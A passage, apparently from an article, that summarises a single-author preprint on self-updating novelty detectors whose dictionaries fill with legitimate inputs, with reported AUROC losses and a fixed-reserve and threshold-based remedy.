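if b is below 1 and a is below 1 − b. Otherwise, the dictionary eventually fills up entirely with legitimate inputs. Near the threshold, small changes in a matter a great deal. With b = 0.94, an a of 0.006 leads to a dictionary with 10% errors, 0.03 leads to 50%, and anything from 0.06 upwards leads to 100%.

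Balachandran measured these quantities in 96 combinations of data sets and neural networks for images, text and documents. The straight-line model fitted closely, and b was always between 0.929 and 0.959. No measured slope reached b = 1, which the paper's abstract presents as the threshold. The dictionaries failed because a was at least 1 − b. In streams where novel inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were legitimate. The detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of a version that never updated, and 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. All 96 combinations did worse at the lowest novel share, 1%, which is closer to what many operators face. Detectors that instead added to the legitimate examples lost only about 0.03 in AUROC.

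The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher who plans to release the code only after acceptance, so others need to check the exact figures. The feedback itself follows from how these detectors work.

Balachandran's detector breaks the feedback loop by comparing each candidate for the dictionary with a fixed reserve of legitimate examples. The rate of wrong additions no longer depends on earlier ones, even if an adversary chooses the novel inputs. In the main experiments, at most 11.1% of the dictionary was legitimate. But the protected dictionary did not improve detection either. The detector ranked inputs by its original score, and it caught fewer novel inputs when it used the dictionary for some decisions than when it used the whole false-alarm allowance on that score. Blanchard and colleagues' method avoids this feedback as long as the operator keeps the legitimate sample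 fixed and never adds accepted queries to it.

A detector that never updates can exceed its target false-alarm rate when legitimate inputs drift. In the same study, fixed detectors with thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate refused 19.4% of legitimate inputs. Balachandran's remedy changes only the threshold. If the operator assumes that at most 5% of the stream is novel, the detector can refuse the 9.5% of the stream with the highest novelty scores. Even if all those refusals were wrong, they would make up at most 10% of legitimate inputs (9.5/95). The version in the experiments estimates the novel share from the stream and leaves a margin for sampling error. Where drift had raised false alarms and at most 10% of the stream was novel, it refused 4.2% of legitimate inputs on average. In the median case, it caught about two thirds as many novel inputs as a detector calibrated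 on labelled current data.
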